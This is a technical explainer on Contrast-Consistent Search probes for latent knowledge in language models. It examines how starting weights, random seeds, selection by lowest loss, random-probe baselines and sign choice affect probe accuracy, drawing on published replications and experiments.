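### Weights of exactly zero

If θ starts at exactly zero, the probe gives both texts in every pair the same probability. The gradient for θ is then a multiple of the average "Yes" activation plus a multiple of the average "No" activation. With full-batch training on centred data, both averages are zero, so training changes only b, and the probe settles at the constant solution, with an output of 0.4 for every text.

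The loss has a sharp peak at this point and falls as soon as θ moves away. The slope is about 0.096 times mean|θ·d| at an output of 0.4, compared with 0.125 times at an output of 0.5. The gradient isn't strictly defined at the peak, but software returns zero because it treats the tie between p+ and p− the same way for every pair, and the contributions cancel.

Small batches do not average to exactly zero, which upsets this cancellation. The training set does not either if the researchers centre the data before setting aside the test questions. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned and undated list, reports that the original code does this. With 600 training questions out of 1,000, each entry of the training averages would typically differ from zero by about 0.03 standard deviations.

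Even exact centring leaves rounding errors, perhaps around 10⁻⁸ in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Plain gradient descent would take a very long time to build anything from them. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, behaves differently. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and its step is

learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

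where ε is usually 10⁻⁸. The division largely cancels the size of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ still produces about half a normal step. Rounding errors can then take over the role of the random start. As soon as θ leaves zero, the slope of the tent carries it further.

### Small and large random weights

Training moves small random weights θ away from the constant solution immediately. The direction of θ determines which optimum training reaches, and its size has little effect. Multiplying a small θ by ten doesn't change the sign of any θ·d, so the answers and the direction of the next step stay the same, at least while the linear approximation holds.

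Large starting weights can instead stall training, because they can produce scores at which the sigmoid is almost flat. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of zero, about 0.00005 at a score of 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a score of 20. If nearly all the scores are this large, plain gradient descent barely changes the probe, and after 1,000 steps it is still essentially random. Its loss may still be high, for instance when both outputs of most pairs are near 1, so a high loss that hardly changes during training is a useful warning of this problem.

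Adam can still train the probe from some of these starting values. With θ = 0 and b = −20, every output is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the gradient for b is about −8 × 10⁻⁹. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would move b by less than 10⁻¹⁰ in its first step. Adam's first step is about 45% of its normal size, and its later steps grow as the gradient does.

Adam does not help when b = +20. In single precision, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 for scores above about 17, so its computed slope is exactly zero and Adam has no gradient to rescale. Weight decay still shrinks b, but only slightly. In AdamW, a version of Adam, with the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.01, b would fall from 20 to about 18.1 over 1,000 steps, and the probe would still output 1 for every text.

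A probe that starts with a large bias or large weights is in effect never trained. A large bias leaves it at the constant solution, where it gives the same output for every question, while large weights leave it with an arbitrary division of the questions.

### The starts in published code

The original CCS code starts the probe from a random vector of length one that includes the bias b as an entry, which the bug list describes as weird. This is probably harmless. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so b typically starts at about 1/√4097, or 0.016, which shifts the outputs by about 0.004.

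Farquhar and colleagues set b to zero and draw each weight from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve without its extreme tails) with standard deviation 1/√m, where m is the number of entries in an activation. θ again has a length close to one, so the two initialisations are nearly the same.

Whether such a start is small depends on the scale of the activations. Farquhar and colleagues rescale each entry to a standard deviation of about one, so a typical starting score has a magnitude of about 1. Many outputs therefore start near 0.3 or 0.7, where the small-weight formula is only roughly accurate. If every activation had length one instead, a typical starting score for GPT-J would be about 0.016, and the formula would be very accurate. According to the bug list, the released code rescales the lengths of whole vectors, while the paper describes rescaling each entry, and the GitHub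 version does not normalise the variance by default. The same random vector can therefore give much larger starting scores in one implementation than in another.

According to the same list, the GitHub version also lacked the linear probe's sigmoid. Without it, small starting values give outputs near 0 instead of 0.5. Training then raises b at first, the reverse of what the formula predicts. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the replication on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, Roger (2023) warns that both original releases contain major bugs and recommends other code. Comparing starting values across studies therefore requires checking which version each study used.

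The optimiser quickly overwrites the starting weights. For T5, Farquhar and colleagues use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. T5's activations have 1,024 entries, so a typical starting weight is about 0.03 in size. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by 0.01, so about three steps in the same direction can cancel a typical weight. But the way the starting weights divided the questions can last, because those first steps have already strengthened that division.

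Part of θ's starting value can also survive training for a different reason. Every gradient for θ is a combination of training activations, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of θ that is at right angles to all of them. This part can be large. The blog tutorial *discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, adapted from the original code, trains on 75 of 100 Amazon reviews and uses a DeBERTa model whose activations have 1,536 entries. After centring, the 150 training activations span at most 148 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,388 in which the training data do not constrain θ.

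The tutorial sets no starting values, so PyTorch draws the weights and b uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m by default. About 90% of the squared length of this random θ lies in the untested dimensions. That part does not affect the training loss, but it can change the answers to new questions. The tutorial trains with AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately and so can alter this part too, but the training data still provide no evidence about what it should be.

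*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that grew out of work at the research group EleutherAI. Its improved version of CCS replaces Adam with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. In its standard form, L-BFGS builds its steps from gradients alone, so the part of the starting values that the data do not test would stay unchanged. The package also adds learnable scaling parameters to deal with the sign ambiguity, but these do not determine which feature the probe finds. The paper does not state the starting values.

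Some other probing software does start weights at zero. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token of a text, start with one set of weights at zero and another at random values. With the zero set, the probe gives every token equal weight at first. Unlike CCS, these probes train on labels, so they do not depend on their own first guesses.

Documented collapses to a constant output seem to be rare, although no systematic count appears to exist. Roger used 10 seeds and Farquhar and colleagues used 50, and neither paper describes a collapse. The nearest case comes from Fry and colleagues, whose modified objectives produced probes that were more accurate but had outputs clustered around 0.5. Those probes had not collapsed, because their outputs still differed enough to rank the two texts of a pair.

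The slope of the loss around the constant solution suggests that few ordinary random starts will collapse, but the usual practice of reporting only the lowest-loss run out of ten would hide any that did. A collapsed probe has a loss of 0.2, so it is discarded whenever another run does better. Farquhar and colleagues report every seed, but mainly as accuracies, and a collapsed probe has the same 50% accuracy as one that has confidently learned an irrelevant feature.

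## How much do the results change when only the random seed changes?

On some datasets every seed gives almost the same accuracy, while on others accuracy ranges from chance to above 90%. Three sets of experiments have measured this variation by changing only the probe's starting values and keeping the language model, texts and training procedure fixed. Their results seem to conflict at first.

### A random word at the end of each prompt

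Farquhar and colleagues used the language model Chinchilla-70B and film reviews from IMDb. Their normal prompt turns each review into a pair of texts, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The modified prompt adds a word after this answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so the word doesn't indicate which text is true.

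CCS was trained with 50 seeds. Every training step used the whole dataset without shuffling, so the probes differed only in their starting values.

The unsupervised methods classified sentiment accurately with the normal prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the extra words. Farquhar and colleagues then checked whether the probes had sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. The top principal component method and k-means had largely done so. The CCS results fell into two groups depending on the seed. A substantial number of seeds produced probes that separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and the others did not.

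One would expect this split from a loss with several optima. It is less clear what the probes from the other seeds learned, since they followed neither the word nor the sentiment. They may have learned a combination of the two, such as whether a review is either positive with "Banana" or negative with "Shed". A probe that tracked this combination perfectly would score 50% on both sentiment and the word, so neither measure would reveal it.

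The same test on DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of an encyclopedia text from two choices, split the CCS seeds more cleanly into those that produced a probe for the correct topic and those that produced a probe for the extra word. The correct answer was the most prominent feature in these activations and the extra word was second, so the top principal component method and k-means did well. CCS sometimes ended on the less prominent feature, as in the example with two features and two starts.

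Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 further trained to follow instructions. The extra words affected this model less, and unsupervised methods could still recover the correct answers. But the CCS results again varied with the seed, and with some seeds the probe learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed".

### A character who is wrong about companies

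Real datasets are unlikely to contain a distraction as crude as a random last word, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried one that the model has to infer from the prompt.

The task is again DBpedia. Each prompt begins with three solved examples in which a character called Alice picks the topic of a short text. She is always right in the normal version, but in the modified version she answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she does this because she dislikes capitalism. A fourth text follows, and the two prompts in each pair end with Alice choosing different topics for it. Half of these texts are about companies, and the rest cover thirteen other topics.

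CCS on Chinchilla was accurate on both halves with the normal prompt. With the modified prompt, it stayed accurate on the other topics, but on companies the probes from almost half of the seeds matched Alice's wrong answers, while the rest gave the correct topic. That share is a rough estimate, since its standard error with 50 seeds is about 7 points. The top principal component method and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

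A probe that follows Alice is right about nearly all the other topics and wrong about nearly all the companies, so its overall accuracy is close to 50%, the same as for a probe that has learned nothing. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this confusion by reporting the two halves separately and choosing the sign using only the other topics.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of the seed than about what the model knows. Each text ends with a claim about what Alice says, and in the modified version the accurate claim gives the wrong topic. A probe that follows Alice's answer may therefore be tracking whether the last sentence is true as written. Either way, the activations were identical for all 50 seeds, yet different seeds produced probes that gave opposite answers about companies.

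This distraction also had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, where accuracy was high on both halves under both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a more insistent prompt might change this, but did not test it. They also attribute part of the result to luck, because the activations were also grouped by company and non-company, and that grouping could easily have been the most prominent. The ordinary T5-11B failed in another way, with CCS probes that reached only about 60% on the other topics, with or without the modification. They did much better on companies, probably because they had learned to recognise companies and little else.

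Probes trained from different seeds can also all learn the same wrong feature. When the prompt states Alice's opinion of each film review outright, the Chinchilla probes no longer learn different features depending on the seed, and they predict her opinion instead of the sentiment.

### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Those prompts contain a planted distraction. Schouten and Bloem used prompts without one and trained CCS with 30 seeds on nine datasets, again using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They read the activation at two positions, the answer and the period token after it.

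| Accuracy (%) of the lowest / median / highest seed | Answer token | Period token |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities and countries | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 94 / 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| ent_bank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
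| snli | 49 / 86 / 90 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

Changing the seed changed the results by at most 2 points on the first five datasets, but could change them by more than 40 points on ent_bank and snli, which both concern what follows from given sentences. The instability also depends on the token, since ent_bank was stable at the answer token and snli was much steadier at the period token. The more stable token can give worse results. On ent_bank, the typical seed reached 93% at the unstable period token, while no seed exceeded 87% at the answer token.

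The high medians show that most runs on these two datasets succeeded. Schouten and Bloem also report means of 82% for ent_bank at the period token and 71% for snli at the answer token. If every run had scored either the median or the minimum, these means would imply that about a quarter of the ent_bank runs and two-fifths of the snli runs failed.

These shares are only rough, because the two sets of published figures do not fully agree. For ent_bank at the answer token, the reported mean is 79%, but the lowest seed in the table scored 84%. For IMDB at the period token, the reported standard deviation is 7 points, but the lowest and highest seeds are only 2 points apart. Neither pair of figures could come from the same 30 runs. Both sets show the wide spread for ent_bank at the period token and snli at the answer token, so the main finding does not depend on which set is right.

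Several of the lowest accuracies are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem cannot have chosen whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each test set. This makes failed runs easier to recognise in their results.

### What one failed run can hide

Suppose a researcher runs CCS once on snli, gets 49%, and concludes that Llama-2 does not represent whether one sentence follows from another. Another seed reaches 90% on the same activations, so the conclusion is wrong. If two-fifths of runs fail this way, three independent runs would all fail only about 6% of the time.

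A high accuracy is better evidence than a low one, but the best of many seeds is partly luck. If 30 probes guess independently on 200 test questions, the best will score about 57% on average. The best seed on COPA scored 68% at the answer token, well above that. Schouten and Bloem take this as a sign that the model did not cause the low median. The 61% on RTE at the same token is closer to what guessing could produce.

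More seeds do not always help. On DBpedia with T5-11B, Farquhar and colleagues found that every unsupervised method performed at about chance, including CCS with 50 seeds, while the supervised probe solved the task. They conclude that the activations encode the answer linearly but may not encode it prominently enough for unsupervised methods to find.

This conclusion is plausible, but they measured supervised accuracy on the training data. With 2,048 inputs per question, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of up to about 2,000 questions, so even a perfect score could mean very little. Burns and colleagues provide better evidence. Their supervised probes for T5 averaged 84.6% on held-out questions from ten datasets, including DBpedia.

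### Similar directions from ten seeds

Roger obtained a more reassuring result in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He trained CCS ten times on each dataset and compared the resulting directions θ by cosine similarity. When the probes were accurate, which was the case for UnifiedQA and for GPT-J on IMDb, he found roughly the same direction each time.

"Roughly the same" is meant loosely here. Roger counts a cosine similarity of 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, as already quite big because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity typically has a size of about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. This is 0.03 for UnifiedQA and 0.016 for GPT-J, so 0.4 is far more than chance would produce.

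Two probes at such an angle may still give the same answers. Suppose each θ is the sum of a shared part s and a leftover part that differs from seed to seed. If the leftovers all have the same length and are at right angles to s and to each other, the cosine similarity between two probes is

|s|² / (|s|² + |leftover|²)

A value of 0.4 then means that the shared part makes up 40% of each probe's squared length. If the activations barely vary along the directions that make up the other 60%, that part has almost no effect on the scores, and the two probes agree on nearly every question. Random starting values that training never removed would produce this kind of leftover part.

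Even two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can disagree on many questions if the activations vary a great deal along the small difference between them. Fry and colleagues used cosine similarity in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* and suggest that future work should also measure how often two probes agree on the test pairs.

Agreement between probes trained from different seeds needs a baseline, because accurate probes often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Two probes with accuracies a and b and independent errors agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. For two probes that are 90% accurate, this is 82%, so agreement of 85% would be unremarkable.

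Roger's result is compatible with the large spreads elsewhere, partly because he kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, different seeds also gave similar results on the datasets where CCS works best, as one would expect if a single feature dominates the differences within their pairs.

Results can vary between seeds even when the model can solve the task. The best seed on ent_bank reached 94% at the period token, so a supervised probe could presumably do about as well and the dataset would pass Roger's filter. Yet other seeds scored 48% at the same token. Running ten seeds on datasets without a rival feature would not have revealed this variation.

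### Twenty directions that all work

Roger also tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. His method, recursive CCS, uses an idea from Nora Belrose. It trains one probe as usual, then a second whose direction must be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on.

Roger trained 20 mutually orthogonal probes on all the datasets together, and average accuracy fell only slightly from the first to the last. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concludes that at least 20 orthogonal directions are good candidates for what the model believes, and that ordinary CCS finds one of many.

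This matters for Burns's hope that a model represents only a few truth-like features, so that a few extra bits of information would identify the right one. Choosing one of 20 candidates takes between 4 and 5 bits. But Roger found that combinations of the candidates often work as well, and choosing which of the 20 to include in a combination takes 20 bits.

However, 20 working directions do not have to be 20 different features. Suppose, for example, that truth lies along one dimension of the activations, and the activations hardly vary along a second. One probe has θ = (0.6, 0.8) and another has θ = (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. For an activation of (1, 0) the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and for (−1, 0) they are −0.6 and −0.8. The two probes give the same answers because both have a positive weight on the truth dimension, and their weights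 on the second dimension have no effect.

The same construction extends to 20 probes. The squared cosine similarities between a feature and any set of orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so 20 directions could each have a similarity of √(1/20), or about 0.22, with the same truth feature. Each would classify well as long as the activations varied little enough along the component of its direction orthogonal to the truth feature.

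Roger's two results are therefore compatible. The ten seeds show which direction training finds when nothing restricts it, and the recursive test shows what is left once the directions already found are excluded. Both results would follow if the model had a single dominant truth feature and each θ pointed only partly along it, or if the model stored truth in many partly redundant ways and training tended to find one of them.

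Roger subtracted the average activation of the false texts from the average for the true ones, removed the resulting direction from the data, and retrained the probes. Both CCS and the supervised probe fell to about 50%. This suggests that one direction holds all the linearly available information, but that direction could still combine many features. If 20 separate dimensions each carried a copy of the answer, the difference between the averages would combine all 20, and removing that one direction would make the averages equal in every dimension. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, using random numbers in place of activations. Two dimensions each predicted the label, and removing the difference between the averages still ruined the linear classifier.

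Twenty probes trained from different seeds can all read the same feature and still differ in their other components. They agree only while the activations stay nearly constant along those components. This may not hold on new kinds of text, so probes that agreed on the original texts may disagree there.

### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

The usual remedy for unstable runs is to do ten and keep the one with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did. This can discard collapsed and stalled runs. It can also discard runs that found the wrong feature, but only if less accurate runs tend to have higher loss across seeds.

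A great deal rests on this relationship. Take the rough estimate for snli, with two-fifths of runs failing, and suppose that the researchers keep the best of ten:

| Relationship between loss and accuracy | How often the selected run is a failed one |
|---|---|
| Failed runs always have a higher loss | about 0.01% |
| Loss is unrelated to accuracy | 40% |
| Failed runs always have a lower loss | about 99.4% |

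No published study appears to report both the loss and the accuracy of each seed. Burns and colleagues report only the selected runs. Farquhar and colleagues, like Schouten and Bloem, report accuracies for all their seeds but not the losses.

The indirect evidence on whether choosing the lowest-loss run helps is mixed. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues rule out any general guarantee that it does. If the more prominent feature usually ends with the lower loss, as in the two-feature example, this choice would help on Chinchilla's DBpedia activations, where the correct answer is more prominent than "Banana" and "Shed". It would do harm on IMDb, where "Banana" and "Shed" are more prominent than the correct answer.

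Burns and colleagues report one encouraging case in which lower loss went with higher accuracy. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. They used the encoder's activations because these generally gave the lower loss. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the encoder than with the decoder on ordinary prompts (82.1% against 81.0%), and much higher after a series of absurd wrong answers (83.8% against 73.5%). But this is a single comparison between different activations, so it is weak evidence about ten runs on the same activations with different seeds.

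Selecting on the training loss also favours runs that overfit, as Roger's probes often did. Since the loss needs no labels, researchers could compute it on held-out pairs and select on that instead. This would penalise probes that label the training questions arbitrarily, but not probes that detect an irrelevant feature of the prompts, such as the extra word, which is just as easy to detect in new prompts.

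A different loss may not solve the problem either. Burns and colleagues also tried bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences within pairs form two tight groups. It minimises

(variance below zero + variance above zero) / total variance

and keeps the best of 20 random starts. Because the loss is a ratio, a feature gains nothing from being large, so this method lacks CCS's preference for high-variance directions. But "Banana" and "Shed" could form two very tight groups, and selection would then favour them. Its average accuracy in 2022 was 70.2%, about a point below CCS.

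Choosing among seeds is much safer in supervised probing, because the selection criterion measures what the researchers want. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training each probe with 100 seeds and keeping the one with the lowest loss on labelled validation data. Compared with the median seed, this reduced test loss by only 0.008 on average, while a better probe design reduced it by 0.039. For CCS, choosing the right seed can raise accuracy by 40 points, but the selection criterion has no established connection to accuracy.

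*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) compares its own method with CCS, run with the original settings. It reports CCS's best accuracy over all layers and both signs, which is 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (helpfulness). The margins printed beside these figures are 0.003 or less, which would be unsurprising if each figure already comes from the lowest-loss run of ten. The 53% could mean that the activations contain little information about helpfulness, or that the lowest-loss run found something other than helpfulness.

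## How accurate is a probe that has never been trained?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes at their random starting values, before any training. Burns and colleagues had not tested this.

These random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Roger calls this very high, but he finds that CCS and supervised probes do better than lucky random probes would. He recommends always comparing future results with random probes, because comparing them with 50% is misleading.

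Burns replied in the comments that he agreed with the recommendation but not with Roger's summary that CCS beats random probes "not by a huge margin". He pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors by a factor of five. However, random probes achieve 25 of the 45 percentage points between guessing (50%) and 95% without any training.

Roger's 75% comes from tests of only two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and his 90% threshold for supervised probes favours datasets on which random probes also do well. Burns found the result unsurprising for UnifiedQA, which had extra training in answering questions, and for easy datasets like IMDb. But he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, and recalled one narrow test of his own in which random directions scored close to chance. The 75% is therefore not a general figure, and it is not comparable with the 71.2% that CCS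 averaged in 2022 over many harder datasets.

The details of the random start matter less here than in training, because the answer to a question depends only on which of its two texts gets the higher score. The bias adds the same amount to both scores and the length of θ multiplies both by the same number, so only the direction of θ affects the answer.

### What the sign choice adds

Without the sign choice, random probes would average exactly 50%, because the directions θ and −θ are equally likely and their accuracies sum to 100%. Keeping the better sign turns every score below 50% into one equally far above it, so the average becomes 50% plus the average distance from 50%.

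Some of that distance is due to chance. A probe that answers two questions by coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time, both wrong a quarter of the time, and one right half the time. After the sign choice, its scores in these cases are 100%, 100% and 50%, so its expected accuracy is 75%.

Larger test sets leave less room for this. On n questions, the accuracy of a coin-flipping probe has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. This gives

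average accuracy after the sign choice ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√n

| Test questions | Standard deviation (points) | Average after the sign choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 52.8% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 52.0% |

Burns and colleagues tested on 400 questions per dataset, or 200 for the smallest, so chance alone would raise a useless probe's accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Chance can't explain an accuracy of 75%, which is ten standard deviations above guessing on 400 questions.

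A random probe's answers are correlated. Suppose the activations for favourable and unfavourable reviews form two clumps. A random direction will then tend to get most of the favourable reviews right or most of them wrong. Accuracies end up far above or far below 50%, and the sign choice moves the low ones above 50%. Roger describes this choice as extracting one bit from the test labels. It adds 2 points of accuracy for a probe whose answers are independent coin flips, and can add 25 points or more when the activations are already sorted by the answer.

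### How salience raises the score

A short derivation shows how salient the answer has to be for this to happen. It does not come from a published paper.

As before, let d be the centred difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations of a question. Split it into two parts:

d = y·m + e

Here y is +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and m is a fixed vector, the part of the difference that depends on the answer. Everything else is in e, which averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ. The trace of Σ is the variance of e added up over all dimensions. The salience of the answer is then

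r = ‖m‖/√trace Σ

We now draw each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution. The useful part of the score, θ·m, then equals ‖m‖·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The other part, θ·e, varies from question to question with variance θᵀΣθ. The average of this variance over random θ is trace Σ, and if the variation is spread over many dimensions, the variance is close to trace Σ for almost every θ. We also assume that θ·e is roughly normally distributed and that the test set is large enough to pick the better sign reliably.

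After the sign choice, the probe gets a question right when

W < r|Z|

where W is a second standard normal number, independent of Z, that stands for the unrelated variation in that question. Plot Z horizontally and W vertically. The point (Z, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability is the share of a full turn in which the condition holds. It holds everywhere below the horizontal axis, which is an angle of π, and in two wedges above the axis, one on each side, each with an angle of arctan(r). Therefore

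average accuracy = (π + 2·arctan(r))/2π = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π

| r | Answer's share of the total variance | Average accuracy of a random probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |

The middle column is r²/(1 + r²), for balanced labels. By this formula, if random probes average 75% accuracy, the answer accounts for half of the variation in the differences. The true share on Roger's easy datasets may be lower. If the unrelated variation is concentrated in a few dimensions, some random directions largely miss it, so the average accuracy can be higher for the same r.

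The formula matches a direct count in the earlier example with two features. Truth had size 2 there and the irrelevant feature had size 3, so r = 2/3 and the formula gives 69%. In the direct count, 37% of random directions follow truth and score 100%, while the other 63% follow the irrelevant feature and score 50%, for an average of 69%.

But no single probe in that example scores close to 69%, so the average can describe random probes poorly. In the many-dimensional case with r = 1, their accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. One random probe in ten would score above 95%, and the best of ten, chosen by test accuracy, would average about 95%. A trained probe that beats the random average of 75% by 20 points would do no better than that. Roger's statement about lucky probes is therefore more useful than the gap between the averages.

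Preprocessing also affects r. If a few entries of the activations vary greatly for reasons unrelated to the answer, they inflate trace Σ and move a random probe's accuracy towards 50%. Rescaling every entry to the same variance reduces their influence. A random baseline is therefore comparable only with trained probes that use the same preprocessing.

### What a random score can and cannot show

A high random score means that the correct answer, or something that coincides with it on that dataset, accounts for much of the difference that remains between the activations in each centred pair. Burns similarly took it as a bit of additional evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient. To explain Roger's twenty orthogonal probes, he suggested that many planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. This also explains why random planes often separate them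 reasonably well.

Contrast pairs and centring add to this salience because both reduce unrelated variation before any training. A random probe also benefits from them, which makes it a good baseline for CCS. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the training added.

A model can contain the information even when random probes score low. Suppose the unrelated variation is spread equally over 1,000 dimensions and r = 0.1. A random probe then averages 53% accuracy. But a probe that points exactly along m picks up one-thousandth of that variation, so its signal is 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2 standard deviations, and it gets 99.9% of the questions right. The 53% average does not show whether CCS would find that direction.

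Training can still help when random probes score highly. If random probes average 75% accuracy and every CCS run reaches 95%, training has made an unreliable method reliable. But it may have done so simply by moving the probe towards the direction of greatest variance, which the top principal component method finds without any consistency loss. Comparison with random probes does not show whether this explains the improvement.

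The score alone also does not establish whether the language model learned the feature. Favourable and unfavourable reviews use different words, and some of that difference might survive in the activations of a network with random weights. Testing such a network is a separate control.

Another of Roger's results is harder to attribute to luck. He trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and it was not significantly less accurate than separate probes for each dataset. He concludes that CCS finds some property the datasets share, though not necessarily the model's beliefs. This kind of test is strictest when the probe has to use the same sign for every dataset. If ten datasets had unrelated truth directions, a random probe would need the same sign on all ten only about once in 500 tries, whereas it usually would if they shared a direction.

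### Choosing the sign without labels

The conjunctions that Burns and colleagues proposed would show which of a trained probe's two groups means "Yes" (its sign) without test labels. If the probe sorts the questions into groups A and B, joining one question from each group with "and" makes a question whose answer should be "No". The group in which the probe places this combined question should then be the "No" group.

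The argument still works if the probe is inaccurate. If the probe is 80% accurate on balanced questions, a random question from the true "Yes" group has the answer "Yes" 80% of the time, and one from the other group 20% of the time. Both answers are therefore "Yes" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of combinations. For an accuracy of a, the figure is a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of 25% when the probe is at chance. So the combined answer is "No" at least 75% of the time.

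The weak point is that the probe may not classify the combined questions accurately. If it gets 60% of them right and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 combinations gives the correct sign about 98% of the time. But the errors may well share a cause. If the model handles "and" badly, or the probe is sensitive to the longer format, the same mistake could occur on most combinations, and adding more combinations would not help.

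Another problem is that mean-centring can remove the part of the activation that represents truth. If a batch contains only A-with-B combinations, nearly every correct answer is "No", so that part is almost the same throughout and is subtracted with the average. Adding equal numbers of A-with-A and B-with-B combinations avoids this. With accurate groups, one-third of the batch then has the answer "Yes", and the truth part still differs between questions after centring. The A-with-B combinations belong with whichever of the A-with-A or B-with-B combinations mean "No", so where they land determines the sign.

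The 2022 accuracies do not test this procedure, because they depend on labels to choose the sign. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang report in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* that they used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Their work shows that the procedure can be carried out, but its reliability remains uncertain. Measuring that reliability requires many datasets, because a coin flip would also choose the right sign for any single dataset half the time.

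Even a reliable procedure would only orient a probe that had already found truth. A probe that has learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" also classifies the combined questions, so the researchers would still get a sign, with no indication that it is meaningless.

Using a few labels to choose the probe's sign may be more practical. For a probe that is 75% accurate, a majority vote over five labelled questions gives the right sign about 90% of the time. If those questions are not in the test set, this method also removes the 2 or 3 points that a useless probe gains by chance. It does not remove the effect of salience, so random probes would still score well above 50% on the easy datasets.

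### Random probes with the sign fixed in advance

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) built a random baseline of this kind in response to Roger's result. They trained language models to label sums as true or false differently depending on a name in the prompt. The model labels sums correctly when the name is "Alice", but when it is "Bob", the model labels a sum true only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so it labels "3 + 29 = 42" true and "3 + 29 = 32" false. They made 24 such models from eight existing ones, with three kinds of prompt format.

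The main test used probes trained on easy sums with Alice's name and evaluated them on hard sums with Bob's, where the model's output is systematically wrong. The shorter number has at most two digits in an easy sum and at least four in a hard one. Accuracy against the correct answers was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

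For the random baseline, Mallen and Belrose drew directions uniformly, used Alice's easy sums to choose each direction's sign, and tested on Bob's hard ones. This removes the guarantee that a score won't fall below chance, because a sign that works on one set may be wrong on the other.

The trained probes scored as follows. "Mixed formats" means that the prompts came from 13 different templates.

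| AUROC on Bob's hard sums | Mixed formats | Name first | Name last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CCS | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Top principal component, trained on all sums | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
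| CCS, trained on all sums | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the final layer, 1% of the random probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.80, about the average of the best supervised method. Mallen and Belrose conclude that specifying a good direction takes only a few bits. Picking one direction in a hundred takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, whereas the supervised probes used 4,096 labelled examples.

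That figure describes the best-scoring random probes, and the typical one is probably much worse. The arctan formula gives a rough estimate if r is replaced with √2·r, because AUROC compares two statements at a time. If the top 1% start at 0.80, r is about 0.23 and the average random probe scores about 0.60, assuming that the signs chosen on Alice's sums also work on Bob's. The answer would then be far less salient here than on Roger's easy datasets, and the best supervised method would score about 0.2 higher than an average random direction.

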